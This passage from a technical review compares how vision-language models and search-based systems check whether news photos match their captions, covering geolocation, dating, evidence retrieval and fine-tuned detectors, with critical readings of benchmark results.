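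| 200 to 750 km away | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| 750 to 2,500 km away | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.90 |

LLaVA did worst when the false places were nearby, as expected, since neighbouring towns share architecture, vegetation and road signs. Beyond 200 km, more distance didn't help either model, and the 2020 system got worse with distance. The samples were small, so chance may explain much of the pattern across distances. In the 2020 system's original evaluation, on thousands of outdoor photos, its accuracy rose from 0.76 for the nearest places to 0.86 for the farthest.

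Choosing between places is easier than judging one alone, so a checker could compare the caption's place with a few plausible alternatives, such as other cities in the region, and flag the photo for closer review if one of them matches it better.

This approach is limited when the false location is close to the true one. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) asked five vision-language models whether street photos from 30 cities were taken within 150 metres of a claimed place. The false claims named real places 0.5 to 6 km away. No model reached a d′ of 1 in separating true from false claims, a level that gives 69% accuracy with a neutral threshold and equal numbers of each. The models were also overconfident. When they accepted a false claim, they stated a confidence of at least 0.8 in 83.8% of cases.

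Few captions need that much precision, but some do. If a post claims that a photo shows a strike on a particular hospital, a photo of another hospital in town is a mismatch, and these models would often miss it. The test avoided the most famous landmarks, so the models may do better on those.

### Asking where the photo was taken

Instead of comparing the photo with pictures of a place, a checker can ask the model where the photo was taken and compare the answer with the text. This takes only one call per photo and no image search. A simple version has three steps:

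1. Show the model the photo without the caption, and ask for the country, region, city and coordinates, along with the clues it used.
2. Look up the place named in the caption.
3. Compare the two at the level the caption uses. If the model answers "Lyon", that agrees with a caption about France but conflicts with one about Paris.

Leaving out the caption matters because models rely on any location they are given. In another part of their study, Zhang and Wang told the models that the user had taken the photo near a certain place. The hint was true, but the named place could be up to 6 km away. When the photo had few usable clues, the typical error was as large as the distance to the named place, because the models repeated the hint. When the photo was more informative, the errors were between 24% and 69% of that distance, but one of the five models still did worse with the hint than without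 it. A warning that the user might be mistaken helped only with the informative photos. A false caption would probably mislead the models more than a true but imprecise hint.

How well this works depends heavily on the scale. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, took photos from videos in which people work out a location step by step. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro's coordinates fell within a given distance of the true place, in percent and without web search:

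| Distance from the true place | Photos from YouTube | Photos from Bilibili |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 km | 58.1 | 2.1 |
| Within 5 km | 73.1 | 23.4 |
| Within 20 km | 77.4 | 40.4 |
| Within 200 km | 86.0 | 53.2 |

Bilibili is a Chinese video site whose photos mostly show China, while the YouTube photos mostly show Europe and America. Qian and colleagues attribute the gap to regional bias in the models, though one set of photos may also be harder than the other. The Bilibili column appears to cover only 47 photos, since 2.1% corresponds to one correct answer. The models also get hints from the videos, so they might score lower with the photos alone.

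Cities are much harder to name than countries. In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 6,152 street photos from 123 countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 92.4% of them but the right city for only 44.1%. Yet half of its coordinates were within 4.2 km of the true place, so many of the wrong cities must have been close by. A checker that compares only names would count a suburb as a mismatch, so it should also compare distances. These results aren't strictly zero-shot, because the prompt included one worked example.

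Country accuracy varies widely between tests because researchers select photos differently. The street photos in the last test had to contain usable clues. Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSpot*, instead chose 1,455 photos with few landmarks and little text. The best country accuracy among their models, which were mostly from 2024 and 2025, was 77.6%. They report an error of 893 km, which they call a median in one place and define as a mean in another. A mean seems more likely, because a few answers on the wrong continent can raise it a lot.

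Qian and colleagues also made their country test harder by offering four countries, with the wrong ones taken mainly from the same part of the world. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 68.4% of the time. The best open model, GLM-4.5V, scored 43.8%, and the other open models averaged 19.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. One likely reason is that the researchers had used open models to remove easy photos from the test.

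If a checker flagged every caption that disagreed with the model, the accuracy on the street photos implies that it would wrongly flag 7.6% of correct countries and 55.9% of correct cities. Even the country check may produce many false alarms when mismatches are rare. Suppose that 90 of 100 posts have a photo from the right country and 10 have a photo from another one. The checker would flag about 7 of the 90 correct posts. If it also caught all 10 mismatches, about 6 in 10 flags would be correct.

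A less strict rule would flag a photo only when the model's answer is more than 200 km from the caption's place. Based on the table, that would still flag 14% of correctly captioned YouTube photos and 47% of Bilibili ones. The developer would have to set different distances for different regions, or show the model's clues to a person and let them decide. Clues such as road signs or licence plates are also easier to check than a pair of coordinates.

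Web search helps geolocation mainly when the photo has details to search for. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score within 1 km from 58.1% to 65.6% on the YouTube photos. In the country test, where the images had fewer details, web search lowered accuracy slightly on average and reduced GPT-4o's by 13.2%.

Specialised geolocation tools are another option. In 500 tests that the investigative group Bellingcat ran in June 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, but Google Lens beat most of the other models, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. *Pinpoint* (2026), a system that retrieves and reranks possible locations, improved on the previous best method by 1.9 to 4.1 points at country, region and city level on a large set of street photos. Such systems still need a step that compares the predicted location with the caption.

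A location check can also succeed and miss the problem entirely: Trump's photo did show Iran, just not in July 2026.

### A kind of event and a particular event

Tahmasebi and colleagues write that reference images clearly improve accuracy on events, but most of the evidence comes from the German articles. Across the four models, accuracy rose by an average of 16 points on the German articles but only about 1 point on the English ones, where InstructBLIP lost 4 points. The German event questions come from 25 articles, compared with 98 for the English ones.

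This matters because all the questions about an article share one photo, so a model that misreads the photo may get many of the answers wrong. In the extreme case where all answers about a photo are right or wrong together, an accuracy of 0.80 has a standard error of 8 points with 25 articles and 4 points with 98. Actual errors are probably less closely linked. InstructBLIP's gain of 6 points could easily be due to chance, but LLaVA's gain of 28 points is too large to dismiss as chance.

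LLaVA also had more room to improve. Its score of 0.57 without reference images was the lowest event score of any model on either dataset. The models may also have had less information about the events in the German articles, which date from 2018 and 2019, than about those in the English ones from 2014, so that pictures of them helped more. The researchers didn't test this.

Reference images are better at showing what kind of event a photo depicts than which particular event it is. Pictures of a football final contain players, a pitch and a crowd, but so do photos of almost any other match. To recognise a particular final, the model needs a detail specific to it, such as the two teams' shirts, a banner or the stadium. If the news photo lacks such a detail, more reference images won't supply it.

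The forced-choice test measures part of this difference by replacing the events in an article with others of the same class. The first figure in each cell is for English articles and the second for German ones:

| False events | 2020 method | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Same class | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.94 / 0.92 |

The older method lost 17 points on the English articles and 23 on the German ones when the false events were of the same class as the true ones. In this comparison it used a network trained to recognise types of event, so it had little basis for telling apart two events of the same type. The vision-language models lost much less, and InstructBLIP gained a point on the English articles. Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that these models can distinguish individual events.

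That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because the event classes are broad. Müller-Budack and colleagues, who designed the substitutions, give "sport competition" and "natural disaster" as examples of classes. The false event for a football World Cup might be a cycling race, and the false event for a flood might be an earthquake. A model can get both right by telling football from cycling and a flood from an earthquake, without identifying the particular event. Telling one World Cup from the next is harder, and the test doesn't isolate such cases.

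In their own tests, the 2020 system's results depended heavily on the class of event. When the false event was of the same class as the true one, the system separated original from altered articles with a score of 0.94 for disasters, 0.81 for festivals, 0.75 for wars and 0.72 for protests, but only 0.61 for sport competitions, where guessing would score 0.50. They attribute the low score for sport to the many football articles, whose reference images mostly show the same typical scenes. The high score for disasters comes from 53 articles and only six different disasters, so it is weak evidence that the system can tell one flood from another.

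### Last year's flood and this year's

Many out-of-context images show the right kind of event in the right place at the wrong time. If a river floods the same town two years in a row, photos from both years show the same flooded streets. A search for this year's flood may also return last year's photos, and the model would then find that an old photo with a new caption matches them closely. Tahmasebi and colleagues left date checking to future work, but others have tested whether models can date a photo.

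Zhou, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Time*, tested how well ten models could tell the year of 1,028 photos of sports, politics, electronics, disasters and other subjects from 1952 to 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact year for 55.6% of them, with an average error of 1.9 years. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B was right for 48.5%, with an average error of 2.2 years, and GPT-5.2 for 41.0%, with an average error of 3.6 years. The smaller InternVL3.5-8B was right for 13.4%, with an average error of more than 12 years.

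An average error of two years is small enough to catch a photo from the 1990s in a post about 2025, but too large to tell last year's flood from this year's. A checker that rejected every caption whose year differed from Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer would reject 44% of the correct captions in this test.

Ordinary news photos may be harder to date than those in this test. Zhou and colleagues removed about half of the pictures they had collected, including street scenes that gave too few clues. However, they also removed photos with a visible year, which makes the test harder. The pictures came from Wikimedia Commons, where descriptions usually include a date, so the models may have seen some of them with their dates during training.

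Another of their tests is closer to checking a caption. The model read about a historical event and had to choose which of four photos, none showing the event, came from the same year. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 84.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 49.7%. The open models averaged 28.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Choosing among four different years is easier than confirming one, but even here the two commercial models differed widely.

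Models also judge age by the wrong features. Zhou and colleagues showed them two colour photos and asked which was older, then repeated the question with one photo turned grey. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | Both in colour | Older photo in grey | Newer photo in grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3 | 88.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.8 | 87.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.0 | 86.3 | 56.8 |
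| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9 | 90.6 | 24.9 |

GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 20 points when the newer photo lost its colour, even though the scenes were the same. InternVL mostly picked the grey photo as the older one. The effect was smaller for electronics, probably because a phone's design is a reliable clue to its age, and larger for politics and sports. A checker could therefore reject a new black-and-white photo as old, and colourising an old photo might make it look recent.

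Old photos with new captions are also hard to catch because a photo's latest possible date is much harder to establish than its earliest. A visible phone can show that the photo was taken after that phone came out, but old cars, clothes and buildings stay in use, so they can appear in new photos too. To show that a photo is too old for its caption, the model needs evidence such as a building that has since been demolished or a politician who looks too young.

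Seasons and shadows can rule out some dates. Bare trees, for example, are suspicious in a photo said to show Berlin in July. Vision-language models are weak at reading such signs precisely, and the best score for time of day in Wasi and colleagues' test was 33.7%. Dedicated methods do better. A 2018 method cited by Zhang and Wang works out the sun's position from a shadow and compares it with the claimed time and place. It caught 91.5% of falsified photos. But the sun follows almost the same path on the same date every year, so shadows cannot distinguish two floods in the same week of different years.

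CLIP-type models also carry some information about dates. Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025), in *A Matter of Time*, found that the features of prompts naming different years form a curve in chronological order. They then dated each photo by the nearest point on the curve, and tested this with 37 models on more than 10,000 images. This method gives every photo a year, but it doesn't show which detail in the photo the year is based on.

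Early models could rarely date photos that fact-checkers had investigated. For *Image, Tell me your story!*, Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024) collected 1,676 such images from fact-checking organisations in India, Kenya and South Sudan. Given only the image, GPT-4 got the exact date right for just 0.17% of the test images, partly because it often declined to answer. With text from web pages that carried the same or a similar photo, the best result was 7.6% for the exact date and 19.8% for the year.

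Tonglet and colleagues also report an average error of about a year and a half for the best model, but their measure doesn't support this. It gives each answer a score of 1/(1 + d), where d is the error in years, and averages the scores. The model's average score of 0.394 would mean an average error of 1.5 years only if every answer were equally far off. When errors vary, the true average error is larger. For example, errors of 0 and 20 years average 10 years, but their average score of 0.52 would convert to an error of 0.9 years.

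Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* found that chatbots identified places more often than dates, and that when they got the place wrong, they often got the date wrong too. It may be better to ask about the two separately, so that a mistake about the place doesn't carry over into the date.

An earlier copy of a photo establishes the latest date it could have been taken, which the picture itself usually doesn't. If a page from 2025 already carries the photo, it cannot show a flood in 2026, however well it matches the reference images. But Tonglet and colleagues got a usable page from Google's reverse image search for only 66.2% of photos with known earlier uses.

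## Is a reference image better evidence than text found on the web?

In a direct comparison, text from the web helped GPT-4o more than reference images did. Xiao and colleagues gave the model one type of evidence at a time for the same 240 posts from X. It judged 87.1% of them correctly with text and 81.7% with images, when both came from a search for the post's words. But the text mainly helped it accept genuine posts, and with text it missed more real photos that had a wrong caption.

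### Where the evidence comes from

A search can start from the words or from the photo, and it can return text or images. Xiao and colleagues compared these routes:

- Text to text: a web search for the post's wording returns passages about the event.
- Text to images: the same words go into an image search, which returns reference images.
- Photo to text: a reverse image search finds pages that carry the photo, and the model reads their text.
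- Model-written queries: a language model writes questions about doubtful details in the post, and a search for these returns text or images.

The posts about burning oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, which used a photo of a ship explosion in Istanbul, show why the retrieval route matters. Using the post's text to search for other text would confirm that two tankers caught fire, which is true but isn't about the photo. Using the text to search for images would probably return other burning ships that look much like the one in the post. Only using the photo to search for text could show that the explosion happened in Istanbul.

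### One type of evidence at a time

The table gives GPT-4o's percentage accuracy when using Google on 120 real and 120 fake posts. Xiao and colleagues report only percentages for the fake posts with out-of-context images. The last column converts these to counts out of 48, a total that fits all the percentages.

| Evidence | All posts | Real posts | Fake posts | Out-of-context posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
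| None | 70.8 | 50.8 | 90.8 | 45 of 48 |
| Text to text | 87.1 | 97.5 | 76.7 | 37 of 48 |
| Text to images | 81.7 | 75.8 | 87.5 | 41 of 48 |
| Photo to text | 77.9 | 70.0 | 85.8 | 40 of 48 |
| Model-written queries to text | 77.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 29 of 48 |
| Model-written queries to images | 69.2 | 51.7 | 86.7 | 38 of 48 |

All of the improvement came from the real posts. With text to text, GPT-4o accepted 56 more real posts than without evidence but caught 17 fewer fakes. But its tendency to reject posts doesn't explain how the routes rank. With a neutral threshold, estimated from the same bell-curve model as before, GPT-4o would score about 75% without evidence, 79% with photo to text, 82% with text to images and 91% with text to text.

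Like GPT-4o's drop with images from model-written queries, the results for the small open model Qwen-VL-7B contradict Xiao and colleagues' statement that all evidence helps. Five of the eight types of evidence they tried lowered its accuracy from the 60.8% it reached with none. With images from model-written queries, it accepted 91.2% of the real posts and caught only 20% of the fakes. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved with every type, though in one case by only 0.2 points. It did slightly better with photo to text (78.8%) than with text to images (77.9%), so the order found with GPT-4o doesn't hold for every model.

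Retrieval doesn't help all newer models equally either. *WorldFact-Bench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of images, each made up of an original and a copy with one altered fact. Retrieval raised the share of pairs with both images judged correctly from 12.9% to 26.9% for Kimi-K2.6, but only from 8.9% to 10.1% for InternVL3.5-8B.

### Does press coverage stand in for truth?

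The success of text to text on XFacta may depend on how the dataset was built. All the real posts come from news organisations, so other outlets have usually reported the same events. Xiao and colleagues removed search results from the sites they had used to collect posts, but not from other news outlets. Many of the fakes describe things that no reliable outlet reported. A model could therefore score well by answering "real" only when it finds matching coverage. Such a model would reject a true eyewitness post that no newspaper has picked up, and accept a false story that many websites have copied.

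NewsCLIPpings offers a check on this, because a search for one of its captions returns the same pages whether the photo is right or wrong, so coverage alone can't separate the two cases. Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o both text to text and photo to text evidence on samples from each dataset:

| Dataset | Overall, without → with | Real or matched | Fake or mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| XFacta | 70.5 → 89.5 | 51 → 98 | 90 → 81 |
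| NewsCLIPpings | 80.7 → 89.5 | 88.2 → 91.2 | 73.2 → 87.7 |

The gain on NewsCLIPpings is less than half as large, and most of it comes from mismatched pairs. Web pages that contain the photo probably produced much of that gain, since they are the evidence that changes when the wrong photo is used.

Xiao and colleagues also ran their full system on 1,200 claims that Snopes had checked between July 2024 and July 2025. It got 85.5% of the true claims and 93.0% of the false ones right. The true claims didn't have to come from news organisations, so this suggests that the system can do more than detect press coverage. But Snopes picks claims that have already attracted attention, which weakens this evidence. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether the search excluded Snopes' own articles, which contain the verdicts.

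### Posts with the wrong photo

Every type of evidence made GPT-4o catch fewer out-of-context images. With text-to-text evidence, the number fell from 45 of 48 to 37. This happens because the search confirms the text of a post if it is true, and the model then accepts the whole post even though it has learned nothing about the photo. In examples from Xiao and colleagues, the model cautiously gave the right answer without evidence, but confidently gave a wrong one after reading about the event.

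Without evidence, GPT-4o caught 45 of the 48 out-of-context posts but also wrongly rejected 59 of the 120 real ones, so a fair comparison has to count both results. With text-to-image search, it caught 41 out-of-context posts and wrongly rejected 29 real ones. With photo-to-text search, it caught 40 and wrongly rejected 36. The difference of one catch is too small to matter, but the difference on real posts favours images.

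Xiao and colleagues still think it is better to use the photo to find text when checking out-of-context images. They read the model's answers and found that a reverse image search leads to pages containing the photo itself, and the text on those pages is often directly relevant. In one case, the search traced a photo to a Facebook user, which exposed the false caption. The pictures from an image search are loosely related, so the model can compare only general features like the type of scene or the people in it. A photo chosen to fit a false caption usually shares those features.

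They also argue that GPT-4o was more confident with photo to text. On out-of-context posts, its average stated confidence was 85.2 out of 100, compared with 81.0 for text to images. But the average includes wrong answers, and GPT-4o was most confident, at 88.7, with text from model-written queries, where it caught only 29 of the 48 posts. The results on forged or generated images are more convincing. The percentages there fit a total of 29 posts, and GPT-4o caught all of them with photo to text, 26 without evidence and 23 with text to text.

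The two text routes help check different things, so it makes sense to combine them, but this only helps if the model uses both. GPT-4o scored 88.3% with text to text alone, after untrustworthy websites were removed. Adding photo to text didn't change that score when the model reasoned about everything in one answer, and in one example it overlooked the reverse search results altogether. It did better with multi-step reasoning, which examines each type of evidence in a separate call.

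Reverse image search results also need more cleaning. A web page can carry a photo next to a long article about something else. When GPT-4o first selected the relevant parts of the results, its accuracy with photo-to-text search rose from 77.9% to 81.3%, or eight more posts judged correctly. The same step added only one correct post with text-to-text search.

### When a picture gets in the way

Even well-chosen images can lower accuracy when a model already has good text. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) tested this on MOCHEG, a dataset of claims from PolitiFact and Snopes labeled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The claims are text only, so images serve only as evidence. Every model received text evidence selected by professional fact-checkers. The table gives accuracy on 2,442 claims with that text alone, with an added image selected by the fact-checkers,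 and with an added image retrieved by a version of CLIP. The "oracle" column counts a claim as correct if the model got it right under at least one of these conditions.

| Model | Text only | With selected image | With retrieved image | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.509 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.547 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.496 | 0.462 | 0.412 | 0.590 |
| GPT-4o | 0.642 | 0.635 | 0.630 | 0.680 |
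| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.627 | 0.620 | 0.596 | 0.692 |

The selected images made little difference to any model except Llama. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.7 points, or about 17 claims, which could be chance in a single model, but all four models did worse. Retrieved images did more harm. With them, Gemini judged about 76 fewer claims correctly and Llama about 205 fewer. The selected images may not have been the most useful ones available, because the researchers always took the first image when a claim had several.

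The oracle column shows how much a perfect choice of evidence could add, but no real system could choose this way, because the oracle picks the right condition by looking at the correct answer. The oracle score would also rise if a model's answers changed at random, since some of the changes would be right by chance.

To find out when images reduce accuracy, the researchers looked at 112 claims from the validation data where adding an image changed whether GPT-4o was right. Adding the image corrected 51 verdicts and made 61 wrong. Two annotators judged 80 of the images unnecessary and 32 necessary. Unnecessary images were more common among the verdicts that became wrong.

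An image could be unnecessary because it repeated the text or because it was irrelevant, such as one that left out the person or event in the claim, or a plain portrait that added nothing. A necessary image contained something the text lacked. For example, one claim was that a mayor in *The Simpsons* announces from the Bahamas that he has cancelled his trip there because of an epidemic. The text evidence was about a real mayor in Texas who had travelled to Mexico, so only a frame from the cartoon could help settle the claim.

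The researchers address this by splitting the work between two models. An "Analyzer" reads the claim, the text and the image, and assesses in writing whether the image adds important information. A "Verifier" then receives the same inputs along with the assessment, and gives the verdict. With retrieved evidence, the pair scored 0.546, compared with 0.477 for the Verifier alone. Both models were fine-tuned on MOCHEG, so these aren't zero-shot results, but a developer could use the same two prompts with an unmodified model.

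The gain may not come mainly from ignoring bad images. When the researchers removed every image the Analyzer marked as unnecessary, the score was only 0.492. The written assessment helped much more, perhaps because it also explains how the claim relates to the text.

One possible reason images help less is that models check statements against text more readily than against pictures. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted a false statement, such as a wrong colour, at the start of a model's written reasoning. They tested ten open reasoning models on questions that each model could answer correctly without the false statement. On average, the models overcame the false statement 50% of the time with photos of everyday scenes and 86% of the time when a written description replaced the photo. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 40% to 95%, though Qwen3.6-35B did slightly worse with text.

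Lyu and colleagues found that the models still attended to the right object in the photo, but their responses almost never disputed the false statement. A false caption might have a similar effect, but a caption comes from the user. Moving the statement from the model's reasoning to the user's prompt made some models do better and others worse. The gap was also much smaller for charts and mathematics problems, at about 9 points each.

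### Scoring pages for relevance

A successful reverse image search can return many pages, but only a few may help in checking the caption. Li and colleagues first gave GPT-4o the unsorted titles of pages that carried the photo. On NewsCLIPpings, this raised accuracy only from 0.83 to 0.85, because the model caught more of the mismatched pairs (86% instead of 76%) but accepted fewer of the matched ones (83% instead of 89%). It tended to label a pair mismatched if no title mentioned the subject of the caption.

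Their method, CMIE, asks the model to think about the pair before it judges the evidence:

1. The model explains why this photo and this text might belong together, and scores how well they do from 0 to 10.
2. It breaks that explanation into points to check, and scores each page title for its relevance to them, with a reason.
3. It gives a verdict using the explanation, the scored titles, and a list of entities that Google's image analysis associates with the photo.

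In one of their examples, the caption is about a school in Bristol that wants to keep playground games alive, and the photo shows children with flags and a baton. The first step produced a high score of 8 because children at a school event would fit the caption. But the page titles were about the 2014 Commonwealth Games and its baton relay. After comparing them with the explanation, the model identified the photo as part of the relay and correctly classified the pair as mismatched.

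Adding the explanation raised accuracy from 0.85 to 0.87, adding relevance scores raised it to 0.90, and adding the entities raised it to 0.91. The published precision figures imply that CMIE got about 94% of matched pairs and 88% of mismatched pairs right. Rewording the final prompt lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points, so part of the gain depends on the exact wording.

The first step can also mislead the model. It overrated how well the two items belonged together in 1,278 mismatched pairs, more than a third of all the mismatched pairs in the test. The later steps still caught 70% of these, but the rest account for most of the mismatches that CMIE missed. A model asked why two things belong together will usually give some reasons, especially when the wrong photo looks plausible.

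A page can also score high on relevance without settling the question. *SAFE-MR* (2026) separates the relevance of evidence from its sufficiency and from the independence of its sources. A report about a flood is relevant to a photo said to show it, but doesn't establish where or when the photo was taken. Ten pages with the same caption count as one source if they all copied it from one post. CMIE scores only relevance, and a page title rarely gives enough information to judge sufficiency or independence.

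### Working out the photo's context first

Another approach is to establish what the photo shows before looking closely at the caption. The system in *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) first fills in a record of the photo's source, date, location, people, objects, event, and the motivation for taking it, then compares the caption with that record.

COVE collects captions from pages that carry the same photo, finds Wikipedia entries that match what is visible, and has a vision-language model describe the image. The language model Llama 3 then uses this evidence to answer one question about each item, such as the date or place, and answers "Unknown" if the evidence doesn't contain the answer. If the date or place is missing, the system tries to work it out from the other items and Wikipedia, for example by inferring the date from the people and the event. Finally, Llama 3 compares the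 caption with the completed list. Its prompts include worked examples, so COVE isn't strictly zero-shot.

Putting the evidence in order raised Llama 3's overall accuracy from 78.2% to 88.3% on 1,500 validation pairs from NewsCLIPpings. With the seven items instead of the raw evidence, the model caught 89.8% of the mismatched pairs, up from 60.7%, but its accuracy on matched pairs fell from 94.9% to 86.8%. It had apparently taken something in the raw evidence as support for many of the mismatched captions.

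The results on real misinformation were much worse. For this test, Tonglet and colleagues took 624 photos that fact-checkers had investigated, many from India and Ethiopia, and paired each one with its false caption and an accurate one. The table gives accuracy in percent with Llama 3:

| Test set | Predicted context | True context |
|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings | 86.7 | 95.1 |
| Fact-checked photos | 58.2 | 95.9 |

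On the fact-checked photos, COVE did little better than guessing. It caught 83.3% of the false captions but accepted only 33.0% of the accurate ones. Given the true context, it reached 95.9% accuracy, a rise of almost 38 points, so comparing the context with the caption was not the main problem. The 95.9% is somewhat inflated because GPT-4 had written the accurate captions from the same context items that the model received. But in a sample of errors on these photos, 94% came from wrong or missing context items and only about 1% from faulty reasoning by Llama 3.

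The gap between the two datasets also limits how far CMIE's result applies. NewsCLIPpings photos come from newspapers, so a reverse image search often finds a page with a good caption. COVE automatically accepts a pair if the same caption appears next to the photo on the web, and a few rules of this kind, with no model, got 53.1% of the validation pairs right. Social media photos have fewer informative pages, and these pages were in several languages, including Amharic and Hindi. CMIE has no published result on social media photos.

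A list of context items can also help people check later captions, because one photo may appear with many false captions over time. Tonglet and colleagues showed students 30 photos, each with three new captions. By majority vote, the students judged 34.4% of the captions correctly before seeing COVE's context items and 85.6% afterward. A second group saw written explanations from another system, SNIFFER, and improved from 38.9% to 60.0%. Those explanations covered only what was wrong with an earlier caption.

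The starting figures are low because the students accepted most captions, although 68 of the 90 were false. Always answering "false" would have scored 75.6%, only 10 points below the improved score of 85.6%. The photos also came from NewsCLIPpings, where COVE's context is most reliable, and the researchers used only cases in which the system had correctly rejected the earlier caption.

### What the competition winners searched for

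The 2026 AVerImaTeC competition suggests that a photo is often useful for starting a search, while other images are rarely needed as evidence. Cao and colleagues report that human fact-checkers used reverse image search for 67.3% of the test claims, but that hardly any of the annotators' answers were images. Most were text from the pages they found.

The winning team, HUMANE, submitted only text as evidence and scored 0.5455. The baseline, which could also choose an image as an answer, scored 0.1136. However, the runner-up retrieved images and scored 0.5369, three claims behind HUMANE out of 352. The teams used different models and search methods, so we can't tell from their ranking whether images help.

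HUMANE's advantage may have come partly from better text. The organisers had supplied a collection of web pages, but some entries were empty because a login page had blocked the download, and others contained only menus or cookie notices. The team downloaded the pages again with software that controls a real browser, which gave them 24.4% more text about the claims and 15.7% more text about the photos.

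The third-placed system, by Drchal and a colleague, used reverse image search but didn't show the model the pictures it found. Instead, GPT-5.1 received the text of each page and a note that the page carried a similar image. The developers worried that several similar pictures would confuse the model, but they didn't test a version with the pictures or one without reverse image search. The search often returned nothing for older claims, such as those from 2022, and for photos with graphic content.

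Another reason not to read much into small differences in this competition is that an AI model scores the evidence, and its scores agreed only weakly with people's ratings. The model compares the evidence with what human annotators collected. For how fully the evidence covered the annotators' version, the correlation between the model's scores and people's ratings was 0.31, compared with 0.50 between two human raters. For HUMANE's text-only evidence, it was 0.06. The model could mark such evidence down because the annotators' version included the photo, while the human raters often considered the text sufficient.

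### From perfect evidence to the open web

RW-Post, the dataset of posts that Snopes had checked, separates the difficulty of finding evidence from the difficulty of using it. Xu and colleagues tested models without evidence ("closed-book"), with a fixed set of evidence, and with a live web search. The table gives accuracy in percent for the first two conditions:

| Model | Text only | Text and photo | Text and evidence | Text, photo and evidence |
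|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.6 | 34.5 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.7 | 26.9 | 47.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-Chat | 30.9 | 30.3 | 44.0 | 40.8 |

The fixed evidence raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 54 points, and the share of false posts the model recognised rose from 7.5% to 84.0%. Once the models had the evidence, adding the post's own photo slightly lowered accuracy for all three. That is surprising because the dataset is mostly misleading images. A likely reason is that the evidence already described what mattered about the photo.

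That evidence is also better than we could expect any search to find. GPT-4o extracted it from the Snopes articles, where a journalist had already reached a verdict and kept only the sources that supported it. The 84.5% therefore measures how well the model reads good evidence after someone else has done the harder work of finding it.

Three systems built on GPT-4o-mini did far worse when searching the open web, excluding fact-checking sites and anything published on or after the date of the Snopes article. The researchers' own system, AgentFact, scored 57.8%, DEFAME 46.5% and LEMMA 42.1%. Always answering "false" would again have been more accurate than any of them, scoring about 64%.

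Xu and colleagues also tested an earlier version of AgentFact with parts removed. The complete system scored 57.0%. It scored 53.4% without reverse image search and image analysis, and 37.3% without text search. Text search therefore mattered far more here, but the image component still added 3.6 points.

A system can reach the correct verdict even when its image search fails. One post claimed that a photo showed 26 corrupt politicians shortly before their execution in China. AgentFact correctly judged this false, but the evidence it got from reverse image search was the title of a page of stock photos of death row inmates. The human fact-checker had found the original Getty Images caption, which identified the scene as a 2004 sentencing rally for convicted criminals in Wenzhou.

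## Would a fine-tuned model do better?

Fine-tuning helps a lot on pairs like those in the training data and much less on others. Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024) built SNIFFER by fine-tuning an open model from 2023 on NewsCLIPpings, and it judged 88.4% of the test pairs correctly. Li and colleagues got 83% from GPT-4o without fine-tuning, and 85% when they added the titles of web pages that carry the photo. On XFacta's posts, SNIFFER scored 56.1%, while zero-shot systems built on GPT-4o scored between 68.2% and 88.8%.

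Even on NewsCLIPpings, GPT-4o can slightly outperform SNIFFER without training if it uses web evidence better. Given two kinds of web text, it reached 89.5% on a sample of the pairs, and with CMIE's relevance scores it reached 91%.

### What SNIFFER learned from

SNIFFER is a version of InstructBLIP with a 13-billion-parameter language model. Qi and colleagues trained only the layer that passes image information to the language model, in two stages:

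1. InstructBLIP tends to write "man" or "woman" where a news caption has a name. In its descriptions of people in news photos, it used a proper name only 27% of the time. The researchers therefore trained it to reproduce the original captions of about 368,000 news photos.
2. They then trained it on 35,536 mismatched pairs, each with an explanation of what was wrong, and an equal number of matched pairs. GPT-4 wrote the explanations without seeing the photos. It compared the new caption with the photo's original one and named a single conflict, such as a different person.

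In use, SNIFFER also receives a list of entities that Google's image analysis finds in the photo, and text from a reverse image search. The table gives accuracy in percent on NewsCLIPpings:

| Version | All pairs | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained InstructBLIP | 47.4 | 90.3 | 4.6 |
| Trained on news captions only | 49.3 | 89.2 | 9.4 |
| Trained on mismatches only | 82.5 | 89.7 | 75.3 |
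| Trained on mismatches, with entity list | 87.6 | 91.3 | 83.9 |
| Full SNIFFER | 88.4 | 91.8 | 86.9 |
| Untrained, with web text | 84.5 | 76.0 | 92.9 |

The untrained model accepted almost every pair. Training on mismatches let it catch three quarters of the wrong photos without rejecting more of the right ones, so it learned more than a new default answer. (Half the pairs match, so the full system's class figures imply 89.4% overall, a point more than the paper reports.)

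The last row probably covers only some of the pairs, so it may not show that web text can replace training. Qi and colleagues found web text for fewer than 60% of the pairs. If the model had guessed on the rest, its accuracy would have been at most 80%, even if it had been right on every pair with text.

### Why the skill doesn't carry over

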